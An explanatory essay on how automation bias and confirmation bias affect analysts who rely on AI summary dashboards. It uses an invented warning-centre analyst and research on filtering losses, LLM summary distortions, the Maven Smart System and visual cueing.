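# Automation bias and confirmation bias in analysts who use AI summary dashboards

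## What analysts see on an AI dashboard, and the two biases

An AI dashboard is a screen on which software has selected, scored, ranked or summarised a larger body of material for an analyst. Intelligence services, armed forces, fraud investigators and public health agencies use these screens because more material arrives each day than their staff could read. The analyst still writes the judgment and is responsible for it, but bases it on a few dozen items and a paragraph of text.

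Two biases can distort that judgment. Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or credit evidence in ways that favour a view one already holds. People had both biases long before language models, and both are easier to see in an example dashboard.

### An analyst and her screen

Judith, an invented analyst, works at a government warning centre and covers the coast of an unstable country. Each day she has to judge whether anyone is preparing to attack one of its twelve ports. The centre receives about 10,000 reports a day: embassy cables, customs and police notes, translated local news, social media posts, ship-tracking alerts, and short descriptions of satellite images. Reading them all at one minute each would take her 167 hours, and she has eight.

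The analyst's dashboard fits on one monitor. A ranked list of fifty reports runs down the left side. Each port has a risk score from 0 to 100, and a map colours it green, amber or red according to that score. Above the map is a one-paragraph summary, which a language model (software that produces text from patterns in a very large body of writing) updates every hour.

The material goes through seven stages on its way to Judith's report. *Collection* brings in the 10,000 reports, which already lack anything no source reported. *Filtering* discards most of them and keeps, say, 800. *Scoring* gives each of the 800 a number and combines the numbers into a score for each port. *Ranking* sorts the reports and keeps the top fifty. *Summarising* turns those fifty into about 120 words. *Display* sets the position, size and colour of each item on the monitor. In the last stage, *judgment*, Judith herself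 decides which ports to warn, if any.

Real systems merge or reorder some of these steps, and a language model may do several at once. In Judith's system, each stage works only on what the previous stage passed along, so a report that the filter removed cannot reappear in the ranking. Compression is the reduction of many source items to fewer items, numbers or sentences, with some information lost. Judith can undo a little of it through drill-down, which means opening the source material behind a summary or score.

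### Hits, misses and the base rate

Suppose 20 of today's 10,000 reports are relevant to a real attack plan. A relevant report that the filter keeps is a hit, and one that it discards is a miss. An irrelevant report that it keeps is a false alarm. The base rate is the share of relevant reports before filtering, here 0.2%.

Say the filter gets 18 hits. That leaves 2 misses and, since it kept 800 reports in all, 782 false alarms. Its recall (the share of relevant items that it keeps) is 90%, and it wrongly keeps only 7.8% of the irrelevant reports. Both figures sound respectable. But only 18 of the 800 reports matter, about one in 44. The general relation is

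$$P(\text{relevant} \mid \text{kept}) = \frac{H\,b}{H\,b + F\,(1-b)}$$

where $H$ is the recall, $F$ the false-alarm rate and $b$ the base rate. With Judith's numbers the result is a little over 2%. Raise the base rate to 2%, leave the filter exactly as it is, and the result climbs to about 19%. A vendor's accuracy figures therefore cannot tell Judith how far to trust a flag unless she also knows how common the thing is in her own material.

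Misses are also much harder to learn from than false alarms, because Judith can open a false alarm and see that it is wrong, while a miss gives her nothing to open. After a year in the job, she will have a good sense of the software's false alarms but hardly any sense of its misses.

The same terms apply to her own warnings. It is a hit when she warns of an attack that somebody is preparing, a miss when she fails to warn of one, and a false alarm when she warns of an attack that nobody is preparing. Automation bias is one way the software's errors can lead her to make the same errors.

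### Automation bias on this screen

One morning the score for a northern port jumps to 87 because forty websites have republished a two-year-old story about a bombing, and the software has counted each copy as a separate report. Judith warns the port without opening any of the reports, though one click would have shown her the date. Acting on a wrong output of the system, as she did, is a commission error.

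An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In the same week, a harbour pilot in the south sends in a note about unlit boats that anchor near a fuel terminal every night. He writes in dialect, so the filter finds no match for his words and discards the note. The port stays green with a score of 12. Judith has also read an e-mail from a liaison officer about the boats, but the dashboard flags nothing in the south, so she reports the south as quiet.

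The e-mail matters to the diagnosis because automation bias means giving the dashboard more weight than the *available* evidence warrants, and the e-mail was available. If no word of the boats had reached her, she would still have been wrong, but the fault would lie with the filter and it would be odd to call her reasoning biased. The case is less clear if the pilot's note sits behind a link marked "discarded items" with 9,199 others. Whether the note then counts as available evidence is arguable, and probably depends on how much time her managers give her to look.

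### Confirmation bias, and how to tell the two apart

Judith has believed since the spring that the danger on this coast comes from fuel smugglers in the north. Today's summary has one sentence on northern smuggling and one on a stranger who bought diving equipment in the south. She opens the four reports behind the smuggling sentence, searches the archive for more on smuggling, and assumes the diving equipment was for tourism. The software was not at fault, since it displayed both facts, and she might have done the same with paper reports.

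In automation bias, the analyst favours the output's conclusion, whereas in confirmation bias she favours one she already held. One way to tell them apart is to imagine reversing the output while all the other evidence stays the same. If Judith's judgment reverses with the score, she is relying on the score. If she keeps her judgment and starts to find faults in the scoring method, she is relying on her own view. Experimenters can do something like this by randomising what the software favours. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts went with an AI agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time.

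An analyst who dismisses a score may instead have algorithm aversion, which means giving an automated output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Such an analyst discounts the score whichever way it points, whereas Judith, who is convinced of her smuggling theory, discounts it only when it points south.

Automation bias and confirmation bias can lead an analyst to the same wrong conclusion. Judith writes "no sign of attack planning in the south", which is wrong because of the boats. She may have had no opinion that morning, seen the score of 12 and stopped looking. Or she may have already suspected smugglers and stopped because the 12 fit that view. A supervisor who has only her finished report cannot tell which happened, and the log of her clicks may look the same in both cases. A corrected score of 70 would probably fix the error if she was relying on the score, but it might do very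 little if she was already sure about smugglers.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military uses a very large system of this general kind. Project Maven began in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. The software company Palantir then built the present platform, the Maven Smart System. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, its display outlines potential targets in yellow and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue, while a separate recommender proposes which weapons platform and munition to assign to each target. Maven goes a step further than Judith's dashboard, which proposes no action.

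The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. In May 2024 the Army gave Palantir a $480 million contract to expand access from a limited number of operators to thousands of users in five combatant commands, according to Defense News' *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024). The journalist Katrina Manson said in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that every US combatant command was using it by April 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, after the war with Iran had begun.

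According to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, the feeds include intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps, and officials say the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading it all would take 25,000 people working eight-hour shifts. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Manson's count of more than 179 data feeds as of May 2026. Manson says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military integrated language models into it, and 5,000 a day with them. She doesn't say in that article when the change happened.

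The public figures for targets count different things. In March 2026, the head of the US agency for satellite imagery and mapping claimed that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, Tom's Hardware reported, which would be 24,000 a day if it ran continuously at that rate. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts the number of targets struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Harper reported a total of 13,000 over 38 days, or about 340 a day on average. The figure of 5,000 a day therefore describes capacity, and many more targets go through the software than are struck.

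These figures measure throughput, which is compatible with almost any level of accuracy. None of them is a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The little evidence on quality is less encouraging. Manson describes an artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", and Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that Maven had also replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Stanley wants a "golden thread" from sensor data through aggregation and visualisation to the decision, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. A single system is more convenient, but analysts have probably lost the chance to notice when two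 systems disagree, although this is an inference and Stanley did not raise it. The Marine Corps has also moved the filing of its situation reports into a Maven application, so the same platform now handles both the writing and the analysis of some reports.

### Summaries in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies use the text side of the dashboard more than the yellow boxes. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* describes two examples. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise large volumes of open-source material and lets analysts ask a chatbot questions. At the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, software identifies speakers and translates from more than 90 languages, so analysts can focus on the fraction of millions of intercepts that seems relevant. In Judith's terms, OSIRIS works mostly at the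 summarising stage and the NSA tools mostly at the filtering stage.

The CIA has gone further. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* reported in April 2026 that the agency expects to have AI "co-workers" in all its analytic platforms within two years. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, these assistants are meant to help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, and the agency's deputy director insists that people will still make the important decisions. It is a little worrying that the same assistants would help with both drafting and verifying, because a tool that checks its own draft is a weaker check than a colleague who has read the sources.

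### Two positions inside the institutions

The case for these dashboards starts with the volume of data analysts face. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) argued that AI can process far more data than human analysts can, and that British analytical standards demand comprehensive coverage, so an agency that declines to use AI risks breaching its own standards. They worked at CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and based the study on interviews, focus groups and a tabletop exercise with British intelligence officials in 2023 and early 2024. Two parts of the British intelligence system commissioned it. In the foreword, the heads of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and of the Joint Intelligence Committee warned of "drowning in data".

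Their point about volume still holds. In 2023 the US imagery agency alone was taking in 70,000 new data points a second, according to The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, which is about six billion a day. By 2026 the tone had become more urgent. The CIA's director said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). The former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier warned in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the intelligence community could become obsolete before it realized it.

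Other people in the same community worry that fluent writing can hide thin evidence. A human colleague who knows little about a subject usually writes about it haltingly, and readers learn to take the hesitation as a sign that the evidence is thin. But a language model can produce the same confident-sounding paragraph from forty good reports or from one bad one, so an analyst may give the paragraph more weight than its sources deserve, especially when she is short of time. The model can also affect her thinking before she has reached any conclusion, because a summary that opens with smuggling may lead her to treat smuggling as the day's main question.

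Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that speed makes this worse. He says platforms that reward speed and legibility gradually make deep understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. The analytic methods that agencies already teach may not help much. Cold War analysts such as Sherman Kent and Richards Heuer developed them to counter the analyst's own cognitive biases, and the standards that grew out of them assumed that information was scarce and secret. The methods are better suited to confirmation bias, as when Judith has a smuggling theory, than to automation bias, as when she reads a 12 and stops.

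The two positions are compatible. The volume of material means that something has to filter it, but that doesn't settle how much weight the result deserves. Hughes and colleagues themselves warned that AI adds to the uncertainty in intelligence work, and they left the people who produce the assessment responsible for evaluating accuracy and error rates. Those people may not be able to do it. Judith needs fifty minutes to read her fifty ranked reports. If she spent the rest of her shift reading the 9,200 discarded reports at random, she would get through 430 and have about a 9% chance of finding at least one of the two that mattered.

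## What filtering, aggregation and summarising leave out

The filter discards 9,200 of Judith's reports that day, two of them relevant. Another 750 pass the filter but don't make the list of fifty. If an average report runs to 200 words, the 120-word summary is about 1% as long as the fifty reports combined. The system is meant to leave out most of this material, but some kinds are left out far more often than others, and the screen looks the same whether they were left out or never existed.

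### Filtering

A filter gives each report a relevance score and discards everything below a threshold, so a report that just misses the threshold is lost as completely as an irrelevant one. Weak evidence is the most likely to be lost, because the filter scores each report separately, while an analyst would consider several together.

Suppose the odds of an attack on one southern port start at 1 to 500. Five independent reports come in, each three times as likely to appear if somebody is planning an attack as if nobody is. One report alone raises the probability to 0.6%, which is hardly worth investigating. Together they multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$, and the probability rises to about 33%. If the filter only passes reports that each multiply the odds by at least ten, it discards all five, and Judith sees none of this evidence.

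The multiplication works only if the reports are independent. The forty copies of the old bombing story were one report, and a system that multiplied them would have produced an even worse score. A lower threshold would keep the five weak reports, but it would also let in more false alarms, which already outnumber the hits by 43 to one.

### Averages

Scoring turns many readings into one number, often by averaging them. Imagine a health agency that tracks fever cases in 50 regions, with 100 cases in each in a normal week. One region jumps to 500. The national mean becomes

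$$\frac{49 \times 100 + 500}{50} = 108$$

so a fivefold rise in one place appears as a rise of 8%. Whether anyone notices depends on how much the mean usually moves. If the regions fluctuate independently, each with a standard deviation of 10, the mean of all fifty has a standard deviation of only 1.4, and 108 would stand out clearly. But regions share holidays, weather and flu seasons, so their numbers tend to rise and fall together, and the mean may well move by 8% in an unremarkable week. Sometimes it won't move at all. If eight other regions each report 50 fewer cases because some of their clinics were shut, the mean stays at exactly 100.

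Showing the highest regional figure next to the mean would fix this case, since that figure would rise from around 120 in an ordinary week to 500.

Judith's port scores can similarly hide differences between reports. A score of 50 may mean that every report about a port is mildly worrying, or that half the reports describe attack preparations and the other half describe a quiet harbour. She would want to investigate a port with such conflicting reports at once, but the map colours both kinds of port amber.

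### Ranking

The score a report needs to make a fixed-length list depends on what else comes in. A note about unlit boats that ranks 45th on Monday drops to 245th on Tuesday if an explosion in the north brings in 200 higher-scoring reports, even though neither the note nor the danger has changed. Judith can still scroll down to it, so this loss is milder than the filter's, but she has a list of fifty so that she doesn't have to read 800. A report's position within the fifty also matters, and where a ranking learns from clicks, a report that nobody sees can't get any.

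### How the losses multiply

The chance that a relevant report reaches an analyst who reads only the summary is the product of the retention rates along the way:

$$P(\text{reaches the analyst}) = r_1\, r_2\, r_3$$

Here $r_1$ is the filter's recall, $r_2$ is the share of the surviving relevant reports that make the top fifty, and $r_3$ is the share of those whose content appears in the summary.

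For a familiar kind of plot, with rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, an average of 18 out of 20 relevant reports pass the filter, 9 make the list and 5.4 get into the summary. None of the three rates seems alarming alone, but together they remove almost three quarters of the relevant reports. Judith will probably still have enough information, because reports about one plot overlap and five may be plenty. The chance that all twenty disappear is only $0.73^{20}$, or 0.2%.

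For a kind of plot the software has rarely processed, the rates might be 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Of 20 reports, an average of 10 then pass the filter, 2 make the list and 0.6 reach the summary. If the losses are independent, the chance that none reaches the summary is $(1-0.03)^{20}$, or 54%. These rates are invented, and the real ones could be even lower if the system has no category for the event.

### Why reports go missing together

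The losses are rarely independent. Reports about one plot often come from the same district, in the same dialect, through the same overworked consulate. If the filter fails to match the pilot's words for an unlit boat, it will probably miss his neighbour's note too.

Suppose the twenty reports fall into four groups of five, and each group passes or fails as a block. The average number that arrives stays the same, but the chance that nothing arrives goes up steeply:

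| Chance that no relevant report arrives | Independent losses | Four groups of five | All twenty together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plot | 0.2% | 28% | 73% |
| Unfamiliar plot | 54% | 89% | 97% |

An agency that measures only the average share of relevant reports retained would not see any difference between these columns.

Losses at one stage also correlate with losses at the next. Suppose half of the relevant reports use standard language and have a 90% chance of passing each of two stages, while the other half are in dialect and have a 10% chance. Each stage alone would pass 50% of the reports, so multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of 25 survivors in 100. The actual figure is 41, because most reports that pass the first stage are in standard language and so are likely to pass the second. On average, fewer than one of the 41 is in dialect.

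A second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems if it leaves out the same things as the first. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how four models and experts answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. The two larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not invent or distort anything in 75 answers. But all four models left things out, and they tended to leave out the same things.

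### Lost qualifiers

A summary can mention a report's findings and still drop the words that limit them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens in summaries of scientific research. They collected 4,900 summaries, by ten language models, of 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles, and looked for three ways a conclusion can become too broad. A summary may drop a quantity, so that "75% of patients" becomes "patients". It may also put a past finding in the present tense, or turn a description into a recommendation.

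One abstract reported that a weekly dose of a diabetes drug controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It omitted the dose, the 26-week period and the placebo comparison, and added a claim about safety, which the original conclusion had not mentioned.

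Across all models and abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the originals. The models differed very widely. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those 100 abstracts contained one, first after a plain request and then after an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
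|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Setting the models' randomness to zero lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Claude models did best, and their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

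Those models are now old. The researchers chose four of them in January 2024 and tested the other six in March 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with 2026 models. Most of the newer models in the study did worse than the older ones, so it would be rash to assume that later releases have fixed the problem. However, the 2025 rates may not hold for a system that an agency buys today.

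Some of this broadening is also harmless. Few doctors would act differently on reading that surgery "is" rather than "was" associated with fewer cancers. In Judith's work, though, the tense can matter a great deal, because "boats anchored by the terminal in March" and "boats anchor by the terminal" call for different responses.

### Changes of tone

A summary can keep the main facts and still change how worrying or reassuring they sound. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had language models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast interviews. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every original and every summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

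An earlier version, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), gave 21.86%. The whole increase comes from two models added later, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which changed the tone of more than 40% of the interviews. All six models were small or old even for 2025, and the best known was GPT-3.5-turbo, so the average is weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

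GPT-4o-mini's labels were also imperfect, matching the customers' own star ratings on 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of the originals and, independently, 8% of the summaries, about 15% of pairs would appear to change tone even if none did. Its errors on a review and its summary are probably correlated, which would lower that figure. But three of the six models had tone-change rates of only 14.5% to 16% on the reviews, so part of the measured effect may be labelling error.

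The researchers also tested how a change of tone affects readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for those who read the originals. The paper's abstract describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, so summary readers were about 1.6 times as likely to say they would buy.

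This large effect came from an unusual set of summaries. Alessa and colleagues told their reviewers that they had used only summaries that wrongly turned a neutral or negative review positive. In the earlier version's figures for four models, about 4% of review summaries contained this error, and the most common change in sentiment was from positive to neutral. The experiment therefore shows how much a serious error can sway a reader, but not how much an average summary does. The direction of the average error is also uncertain, because *Soft Deception by Design*, a separate study of shopping summaries, found that they systematically inflate sentiment.

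The flattening of tone may be the more worrying of the two for an analyst, because she has less reason to open a cable written in an alarmed tone if the summary reduces it to a neutral sentence.

The order of the material also affects what a summary includes. In the published version, about 10% of summaries gave clearly more weight to the beginning of the source than to its middle. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) also notes that many models ignore material from the middle. If Judith's system feeds its fifty reports to the model in rank order, a report in 25th place may be disadvantaged again because it falls in the middle.

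### Lost dissent and lost sources

When sources disagree, summaries tend to favour the majority view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions and found that their summaries tended to under-represent minority positions. This is partly because many systems treat how often a view appears as a sign of its importance, according to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026). When summarising conflicting scientific studies, models may even report a consensus that doesn't exist.

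Playing down a small minority of reports can be fatal in warning work, though it would only modestly distort a poll. If 46 reports describe a quiet coast and 4 describe boats at a fuel terminal, the 46 do not cancel the 4, because most harbours are quiet on most nights, including many of the nights before an attack. A summary that reads "the south was calm apart from isolated reports" would represent the fifty reports fairly but understate the danger.

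Better summarising cannot restore what an earlier stage left out. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) points out that a summary's quality depends partly on whether the documents selected for it cover the main viewpoints. If only the dialect reports disagree and the filter drops them all, even a perfect summary will show agreement.

The summary may also leave out where a claim came from. Suppose a customs officer cables that a fisherman, whose last two tips were wrong, heard from his cousin that some men may be looking for a boat. The summary might read "men are seeking a boat in the south", which omits the hearsay, the fisherman's record and the word "may". The sentence could have been the same if the officer had spoken to the men himself. If a second cable relies on the same cousin, the summary may refer to "several reports", which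 makes one rumour look corroborated.

Models seem prone to sounding this confident. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites an earlier study which found that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and so hedge little. Judith could use drill-down to find the fisherman and his cousin, but she would first need a reason to doubt the summary, and the words that would have given her one are only in the cable.

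### Why omissions are hard to spot

When a summary omits a fact, it leaves nothing on the screen to check, just as when the filter misses a report. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested how well software handles such omissions in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. They made 80 pairs of summaries, one with a particular fact and one without it. The facts included reasons for decisions, qualifications and quantities.

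They scored each checker by how often it rated the incomplete summary as more likely to have an omission, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eight existing kinds of checker, some in simplified form, scored between 0.50 and 0.64. The researchers' own method changes the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary. The probability should fall more if the summary contains the fact. This method scored between 0.76 and 0.83, but a version that corrected for the effect of rewording alone scored only 0.59 to 0.62.

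The test was small, and the models it used had at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. A more basic limit is that the method can only check for facts that somebody has already named. Judith could use it to check whether a summary mentions the boats only if she already knew about them.

### Human summaries and the unread pile

People leave things out too, so a fair test compares a machine's summaries with a person's. Peters and Chin-Yee did this with 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for the digest *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries contained broad conclusions about as often as the articles did. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the experts' summaries. If 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, that odds ratio would mean about 55% of the models'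 summaries did, a little under three times the share.

More recent models still trail people on content. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models on five collections of documents. Crowd workers who did not know the source of each summary ranked the human one above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. They rated the human summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness, but rated GPT and Claude higher on coherence. The human summaries were shorter. These ratings fit the worry that fluent text hides missing content, although the raters judged quality and did not count omissions.

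The study of papers on microbes and cancer is more favourable to AI. GPT-5 gave information that the experts' answers lacked in 62 of 75 cases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 51, with no errors in either. The experts may have left some of this information out as unimportant, but they probably missed some of it too. The models' answers also lacked some information that the experts included.

None of these comparisons included a tired analyst with half an hour to get through fifty reports, who would probably do worse than a medical expert writing for a journal. But two tired analysts are likely to miss somewhat different things and can compare notes, whereas if a whole agency reads summaries from one model, everyone may miss the same paragraph.

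The best argument for the dashboard is that without it, most reports would go unread. Judith could read only 480 of the 10,000 reports in a day, and a random 480 would contain 0.96 relevant reports on average. Even for the unfamiliar plot, the summary gives her 0.6 in under a minute, and the fifty listed reports give her 2 in fifty minutes. For the familiar plot, the list contains 9. Analysts don't read at random, and a good one knows which consulate's reports to open first, so 0.96 is probably too low for unaided work, but the software is still much faster.

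That is a reason to use the dashboard but not to stop at the summary, because in the unfamiliar case reading the fifty reports themselves more than triples what reaches her.

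## How layout, ranking and alerts direct attention

Whether Judith reads the fifty reports depends partly on where they appear on her monitor. She can open all 800 reports that passed the filter, including the customs officer's cable with the word "may" in it. But she can look at only one place at a time, and people see little detail outside it. In a shift she makes thousands of small choices about where to look next, most of them without noticing, and the layout influences many of them.

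### The SEEV model

Psychologists have a simple model of these choices. SEEV stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value, and Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed it to predict where pilots look in a cockpit. Salience is how strongly a place stands out from its background. Effort is the cost of moving attention there from wherever it is now. Expectancy is how likely the person thinks it is that something new will appear there, which depends a lot on how often the place changes. Value is the priority of the person's task multiplied by the relevance of that place to the task. The four add up to a score for each place:

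$$A = s\,S - f\,F + x\,X + v\,V$$

Here $S$, $F$, $X$ and $V$ are salience, effort, expectancy and value, and the lowercase letters are their weights. People look more often at places with higher scores. The table applies the formula to three places on Judith's dashboard, with invented values between 0 and 1 and all weights set to 1.

| Place | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
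| Red alert on the map | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Tenth report in the list | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Source document three clicks away | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The source cable has the highest value but the lowest score. It has no salience because it isn't on the screen, and Judith expects little from it because most of the cables she has opened only repeated the summary. If the dashboard showed the cable's text whenever she pointed at the sentence, the effort might fall to 0.2 and the score would rise to 0.8, just above the tenth report. The value is also her own estimate, so if she believes the summary is complete, she might put the cable's value at 0.3, which would make its score negative.

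A red alert can also go unnoticed. Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that salience alone does not guarantee that people notice an alert, because the demands of the task and the rest of the display also matter. For example, a tenth red port hardly stands out when nine of the twelve ports are already red.

SEEV has done well at predicting where pilots look. According to Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots divided their looking time between areas in light-aircraft simulators, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. Applying SEEV to clicks is an extrapolation. Opening a document takes far more effort than moving one's eyes, so effort probably matters more on a dashboard than in a cockpit.

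The same researchers also pooled 25 simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft straying onto the runway. Pilots missed 32% of these events on average. They missed half when the event was outside the window and was the first surprise of the experiment. Pilots using a "highway in the sky", a compelling cockpit display that guides them along the flight path, missed 55% of truly surprising events outside, compared with 33% for pilots without it. Nothing blocked their view of the runway, but they had good reason to watch the display instead.

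To predict such misses, Wickens and colleagues extended SEEV with a simulated eye that makes two fixations a second, and counted an event as missed if the eye did not reach it within 7.5 seconds. Across six conditions, the predicted and observed miss rates correlated at 0.73. This is only modest support, because with six data points a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten. However, all six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rate.

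### Marked and unmarked targets

A cue is a mark, alert, colour or rank that tells the analyst where to look. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports the classic experiment on the drawbacks of cues. Eight army personnel and eight civilians played scouts in a room with hilly terrain projected on three walls, wearing glasses that simulated a helmet display. They searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines, each of which appeared in 30% of trials. An arrow, which was never wrong, pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, and turned into a frame once the target was in view.

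The remaining 10% of trials also included a nuclear device, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The device never had an arrow, although it contrasted more with the terrain than the other targets did and the researchers had told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else.

As intended, the arrows helped participants find mines much faster, and participants found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. But the arrow to the tank made them more likely to miss the nuclear device, the most important object in the scene. They detected it in 72% of the trials in which it was near an unmarked soldier, compared with 53% when it was near a marked tank.

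Yeh and colleagues explain this as a narrowing of attention around the cue. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. Participants could report only one object per trial, and they found a marked tank sooner than an unmarked soldier, so they had less time to come across the device. Either explanation leads to much the same result for Judith, who finds what the dashboard pointed to and moves on to the next port.

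*Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000), a later dissertation, again found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, and that the effect depended on how reliable the cues were. Later results from other researchers are mixed. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (Nicoll, 2024) reports three experiments using a game in which participants watched over a scene and clicked on threats. In the first, each participant met a rare, unmarked threat repeatedly, and cues had no clear downside. In the other two, this threat appeared only once per participant, and people who had informative cues for the common threats missed it more often than people without cues.

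*Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) tested forty soldiers wearing virtual reality headsets. They judged whether an approaching soldier was a friend or an enemy, and also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Putting a yellow box or a soft yellow glow around the approaching soldier made little difference to whether they noticed the civilian, but they knew that one might appear in any trial. Taken with Nicoll's results, this suggests that cues most impair the detection of things people are not expecting, which for Judith would mean a kind of attack she has not seen before.

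### Marks on medical images

Radiologists have worked for decades with cues from computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray or similar image. The case for CAD is strong in breast screening, where cancers appear in fewer than 1% of cases, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. *The message matters* cites an estimate that initial screening misses 20% to 40% of these cancers. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so CAD ought to help.

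AI assistance seems to improve radiologists' accuracy on average. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* measured how well radiologists separated cancers from healthy cases, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. They scored 83.0 unaided, and 84.0, 84.3 and 88.4 under three ways of using AI. The two smaller gains are less than the margin of error, which is about three points either way. After seeing the AI's interpretation, the radiologists most often added calcifications, the smallest lesions and the easiest to miss, at a rate of about one for every 41 breasts.

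An average like this can rise even if radiologists get worse at finding the cancers the software did not mark. The 2022 study of soldiers reviewed earlier research on CAD and reported that prominent marks can draw attention away from other important information, or lead the reader to stop searching too soon, especially when targets are rare. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) helps explain the early stopping. People remember poorly where they have already looked, and they can hardly ever check every item in a complex scene. They therefore have to stop at some point without knowing whether they have covered everything, and a relevant mark can make them stop sooner.

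Eye tracking could test this explanation directly by showing whether radiologists skip parts of the image once a mark is visible. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* set out to measure how soon radiologists look at a nodule in a chest X-ray, how long they look at it, how far their gaze travels and how much of the image it covers. Marks that appear with the image may change the search from the start, whereas marks that appear later let the radiologist first search as usual. According to the paper, many earlier studies had measured accuracy and reading time but few had measured gaze, so there is less evidence that marks change where radiologists look than that they change what radiologists find.

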